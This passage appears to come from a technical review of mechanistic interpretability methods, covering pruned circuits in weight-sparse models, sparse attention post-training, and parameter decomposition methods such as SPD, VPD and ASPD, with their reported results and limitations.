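- **Different behavior on new prompts.** Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had opposite genders. Many of the circuits simply chose the opposite gender to the second name. They failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81 per cent of the time.

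Drori ran the last test with 100 random starting points, 77 of which gave circuits good enough to use. Some of these circuits generalised well and others failed completely, so a researcher who ran the search once could easily have published the wrong explanation.

The search can do this because it has thousands of nodes to choose from and is scored only on low loss and small circuit size. It can remove nodes whose effects happen to cancel, leaving a combination that gives the right answer through a computation the full model never uses. The rescaling of the residual stream also helps. A pruned circuit writes less to the stream, so the final rescaling magnifies whatever remains, turning even a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. When Drori fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in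 another.

This criticism doesn't fully apply to the original paper. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because that gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used average activations. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. One commenter replied that zeroing had generally given larger circuits in their own experiments. Another had seen similar problems elsewhere and suggested a stricter test, in which an adversary restores whichever removed nodes do the most damage. A circuit that depends on a lucky combination of removed nodes should fail this test.

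Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training, which seems right. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than a low loss on the task, because the circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the full, unpruned model. But the replication shows that a readable model doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Researchers still had to pick out a small part of the network for each task, and that step can go wrong even when each neuron has few connections.

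A model that is easier to read can also be used to test other methods. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and at most 8 can be active at once. Most of the model's weights are not zero, but its neurons are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. The researchers then treated these neurons as the correct features and checked whether dictionary methods could find them.

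They gave a transcoder and an SAE the right number of features and the right number of active ones. The vectors that the transcoder's features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the closest true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. The SAE's average was 0.47. This supports the choice of transcoders, but it also suggests that virtual weights can be inaccurate even under ideal conditions, since researchers calculate them from these vectors.

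### Attention with fewer links

Attention may be easier to make sparse without starting again. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, retrained existing models so that their heads attend to far fewer positions. They add a gate to each link between two positions. With q and k for the query and key vectors, the gate is open with probability

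σ(q · k)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas normal attention always lets a little information through. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the model's loss stays below a chosen limit. If the loss is below the limit, training automatically puts more pressure on the gates, and if the loss is too high, it eases off.

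| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Links still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original loss, which is nearly true. For OLMo, the rise in loss means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token is about 5 per cent lower. OLMo also did about as well as before on a range of standard benchmarks. The researchers tested GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens, where 0.22 per cent amounts to fewer than ten links per head for the whole text.

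Circuits also became much smaller. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads to account for 90 per cent of its preference for the right answer, while the retrained version needed 9. Across several tasks and both models, the circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer links.

Draye and colleagues also trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", more than forty heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small" in the original model, compared with five in the retrained version. The researchers could then use the same approach as Kamath and colleagues to find out why those five heads attended to "large". Working out which heads carried the connections in a graph took minutes instead of hours.

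However, this explanation applies to the retrained model. Draye and colleagues started from the original weights and also trained the new model to imitate the original's predictions, so the two probably have a lot in common. But the original needs 61 heads to copy a letter and the retrained model needs 9, so they can't be doing it in quite the same way. The retrained model may have kept the essential part of the original computation and dropped redundant copies, or it may have learned a simpler method. We can't tell which by comparing circuit sizes.

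This might not matter for some purposes. Because the retrained OLMo is nearly as capable as the original, a company could in principle use it instead, and the explanation would then apply to the model people use. Weight-sparse models are far too expensive for that. Nobody has yet shown that sparse attention works as well in much larger models or on tasks that depend on long texts, and Draye and colleagues list both as open questions.

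Sparse attention also doesn't give attention fixed weights. A researcher has far fewer links to explain on each prompt, but the links still change from prompt to prompt.

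## Splitting the weight matrices into components

A model trained to have few connections can compute its answers differently from the original. Replacing an MLP with a transcoder carries the same risk, because the transcoder has many more nonlinear units and can compute things that the MLP can't. Parameter decomposition keeps the trained weights and splits them into simpler matrices, called parameter components, that add up to the originals. If a researcher removes some components, the rest still add up to weights that the original architecture could run.

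Researchers train the components with three aims:

- Together, the components add up to the model's weights.
- On any one input, the model needs as few of them as possible.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it involves few matrices and few directions within each matrix.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, propose that components with all three properties are the network's mechanisms.

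### Two ways to split one matrix

The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, which reads one number from its input and writes it in one direction. If v is the direction it reads and u is the direction it writes, its output for an input x is

(v · x) × u

Take a matrix W with the rows (2, 1) and (1, −1). It turns the input (p, q) into (2p + q, p − q). We can write it as A + B or as C + D:

| Component | Rows of its matrix | Reads | Writes in direction |
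|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) and (1, 0) | p | (2, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | q | (1, −1) |
| C | (2, 1) and (0, 0) | 2p + q | (1, 0) |
| D | (0, 0) and (1, −1) | p − q | (0, 1) |

Both pairs add up to W, so choosing between them requires looking at the inputs as well as the weights. Suppose p and q belong to two features that are never active together. On the input (3, 0), component A gives the right output, (6, 3), and B does nothing. With the other split, the model needs both C and D on every input. A and B are therefore the better choice if the aim is to use few components per input.

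A matrix can also have more components than it has rows or columns. This matters because, with superposition, a matrix may contain more mechanisms than its inputs have dimensions.

### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues proposed the approach in early 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component was as large as the whole model, so a thousand components needed a thousand times the model's memory. On each input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered, kept the top k, and trained those to reproduce the model's output. But gradient estimates are often poor, and researchers had to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms the model uses at once. Even in toy models, APD found the right components only for a narrow range of settings.

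Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced APD with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which uses rank-one components that each belong to one matrix. For a 768-by-768 matrix, each component needs only 1,536 numbers. Instead of using k, SPD trains small networks to predict how far the model can do without each component on a given input, and tests those predictions by weakening components at random. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in toy models, including some that were too difficult for APD. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to small transformers and recovered the two steps of an induction circuit, although the evaluation was qualitative and covered only specific tasks.

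Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that training with random tests alone was not enough, because deliberately chosen removals could still make the predictions worse than random. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the components against an adversary that looks for the most harmful removals.

### How VPD works

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components plus a leftover: W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ. The leftover Δ makes the sum exact. Training keeps it small, and the model should be able to do without it on every input.
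2. Train an importance network that looks at the model's activations and gives each component a number g at every position in the text. A g of 1 means that the model needs the component there, and 0 means that it doesn't.
3. Run the model with each component multiplied by a strength m = g + (1 − g) × r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the component stays at full strength. If g is 0, it can have any strength.
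4. Choose the values of r at random in some runs. In others, let the adversary adjust them step by step to change the model's predictions as much as it can.
5. Adjust the components and the importance network so that the predictions change as little as possible, while charging for every component the model needs.

The charge also rises faster than the number of tokens on which the model needs a component. If it rose only in proportion, two unrelated mechanisms could share a component without increasing the total charge. For a component needed on n tokens in a batch, the extra charge is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). A component needed on 500 tokens is charged about 4,480, while two components needed on 250 tokens each are charged about 3,990 in total, so training favors putting the two mechanisms in separate components.

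The adversary prevents false decompositions that invent a component for every text. For example, a model might have a single weight of 2, which such a decomposition splits into a component of 2 for text 1, another component of 2 for text 2, and a leftover of −2. The three add up to 2, as required. On each text, the importance network marks only that text's component as needed, and removing everything else gives the right answer. The decomposition therefore looks perfect, even though it is only a list of texts. The adversary reveals the problem by leaving the other text's component on and removing the leftover, which changes the weight to 4.

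This strictness is also meant to allow explanations of single prompts to be combined. Suppose one set of components accounts for the model's answer on one prompt, and another set accounts for its answer on a second. If including any combination of unneeded components leaves both answers unchanged, running the two sets together should still give the right answer on both prompts, which a consensus circuit does not guarantee.

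VPD's components are simple, but the rule for when each one matters is inside the importance network, which is no easier to read than the language model. Based on its published dimensions, the importance network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with it.

### A four-layer language model

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 components. After training, only 9,972 of these were alive, meaning that the model measurably needs them on at least some inputs. At an average position, it needs about 205.

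Those 9,972 components form about 50 million pairs, which a person could read in 19 months at one pair per second. The number of components seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' choices. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many components available, 6,500 to 7,000 were alive each time, counted slightly differently from the 9,972. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their features whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. So VPD seems to avoid feature splitting.

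The description is less accurate than these numbers suggest:

| What runs | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All components, without the leftovers | 2.72 |
| Needed components, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Needed components only | 2.94 |

The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training computation, so the 205 components reproduce a noticeably weaker model.

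The adversary does far more damage. After searching for 20 steps, it moved the predictions 0.83 nats away from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. After 320 steps, they were 40.2 nats away. A model that gave every token the same probability would be at most 10.8 nats away. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded components therefore ruin the model's predictions, so it is not yet guaranteed that explanations add up. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness that guarantee would require.

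They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, though VPD performed better on objectives it hadn't been trained on.

### Attention as pairs of components

VPD treats attention matrices the same way as MLP matrices, which transcoders can't do. In the model's second attention layer, 15 query components and 48 key components are alive. Apart from leftover terms, each attention score is a sum over query-key pairs of these components, much like the sums over pairs of features that Kamath and colleagues used. There are only 720 pairs, few enough for a person to look at every one, but the model is tiny, so comparing this number with a dictionary of millions of features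 isn't fair.

In each head, a pair has a fixed strength for each distance between the two words. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated these strengths from the weights, using data only to decide whether a pair normally raises or lowers attention. Most components spanned several heads.

One pair consists of a query component needed on 96.7 per cent of tokens and a key component needed on 99.8 per cent. The pair directs attention in several heads at once to the last few words. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent words in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing other query components made no visible difference. The weights show one mechanism spread over most of the layer, though researchers who study one head at a time would normally credit this behavior to a single "previous token head".

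The same query component also pairs with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Another query component responds to verbs like "is" and "seems". It matters mostly in phrases such as "it is" and "there is", because its fixed strengths are highest with two key components that respond to "it", "there" and "here". The matching is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

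These findings are more general than most explanations of attention because the pairs and their strengths are the same for every text. But they cover only three behaviors in one layer, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace what later layers do with the information.

### Back to chosen prompts

To explain complete predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues used attribution graphs with components as the nodes. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small set of components that preserves this prediction and found only six, which form two paths. One path carries to the next word the information that a princess is female, and the other uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun.

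With only these six components, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895, which would pass many tests of a circuit. But the adversary could push it below 0.0005 by choosing which of the other components to restore. A search that accounted for the adversary kept 150 components, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. The six components are enough to promote "her", but not to suppress the parts of the model that promote other words.

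A commenter had suggested this kind of test for Drori's pruned circuits, and the result supports Drori's warning that a small circuit can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects a large share of published circuits.

A graph for "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", has 160 components. Of the 150 components in the princess graph, 95 also appear in this one at the same positions. This overlap is encouraging for combining explanations, but two sentences that differ by one word are about the easiest case. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 components. They also point out that a graph shows how strongly one component influenced another on a prompt, but not the function that connects them, so the graph alone is not enough to calculate the model's output.

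In a more practical test, the researchers edited a component that is active at the start of emoticons. Changing the direction it writes made the model favor the surprised face, ":o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked an emoticon task because it looked easy for VPD.

### Interference between components

Splitting the matrices doesn't remove interference. Parameter components have virtual weights too, as a note in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out. Thousands of components share a stream of 768 dimensions, so unrelated ones overlap just as features do. The importance network estimates whether the model needs a component, but not whether it needs the connection between two components. Someone reading the 50 million pairs would still have to sort real connections from accidental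 ones.

Interference also explains why Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness. Suppose 1,000 unneeded components each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some output, at random. They mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3 or −0.3. An adversary that keeps only the positive ones gets about 5, so the model would fail the test even if the decomposition were correct. To avoid this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, so it has to find faults that affect many texts.

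### When two features share a weight

Olah and colleagues raise a deeper objection that the real weights may not be sums of separate weights. For example, a large model that has to double two features could use a separate weight of 2 for each. A smaller model with only one dimension for both could store one feature as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers, so that a single weight of 2 doubles both. Adding the large model's weights would give 4, but the correct weight for the smaller model is 2, which is their maximum.

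In practice, Bushnaq and colleagues found something similar in some components, which seemed to do two unrelated jobs depending on whether their input value was strongly positive or strongly negative. The extra penalty on frequently needed components encourages training to separate such jobs, but it can't do so in the doubling example. A component that doubles one feature by itself must have a weight of 2, so a component for the other feature would need a weight of 0, because the adversary can switch that component on too.

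One could accept the shared weight as one component with two uses. Olah and colleagues find this less natural when two features are stored at some other angle, as in their second toy network, because the features then share only part of their weights. These toy examples give a reason to doubt the assumption behind parameter decomposition, but they do not show how badly it fails in a language model.

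Mechanisms that are always used together pose a different problem. If the model needs two of them on every token, no input shows what either does without the other, and the training penalty on needed components does not favor separating them.

### Larger models

The newest results suggest that VPD doesn't yet work well on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used it on one matrix from each of three models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). They showed a language model four pieces of text on which a component was active and one from a different component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time:

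| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Transcoder | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were no easier to recognise than random collections of text. Bushnaq and colleagues had found that their components scored much better when they ignored importances below 0.1, but this didn't solve the problem here. Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, and its inventors might have tuned it better, so the result shows that VPD is hard to scale but not that scaling it is impossible.

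ASPD learns a dictionary of features for the residual stream and gives each feature its own rank-one component, which is active only when the feature is. It trains the components to reproduce the weight matrix's output directly, whereas VPD trains its components mainly by their effect on the model's final predictions. In a deep model, matching the matrix's output gives a much clearer training signal.

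But ASPD no longer requires the components to add up to the original weights, or the model to tolerate every combination of removals. Cao and colleagues dropped both requirements after finding their effects mixed or negative. Without them, ASPD is close to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show is a special case of their framework. The two score about the same on Qwen. ASPD therefore scales partly by giving up the properties that were supposed to make components better than features for global explanations.

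Its components do have some connection to the original weights. Cao and colleagues picked target features, subtracted from the original matrix the components that most influenced them, and measured how far the effect was confined to the targets. For single features in Qwen, this worked 6.7 times as well as subtracting random components, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD.

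They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, which gave 442,368 components and about 98 billion possible pairs. To find the important connections, they multiplied the overlap between two components by a measure of how strongly the two are active together. This score is much like TWERA, so it should also miss a component that reliably switches another off.

With these scores, Cao and colleagues traced the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Removing one query component and one key component from a head greatly weakened the attention that helps the model avoid repeating the wrong name. But they were looking for a circuit that other researchers had already described. Some of the components were also too broad. For example, one responds to the word after any name, whereas the known mechanism has to pick out the word after "John".
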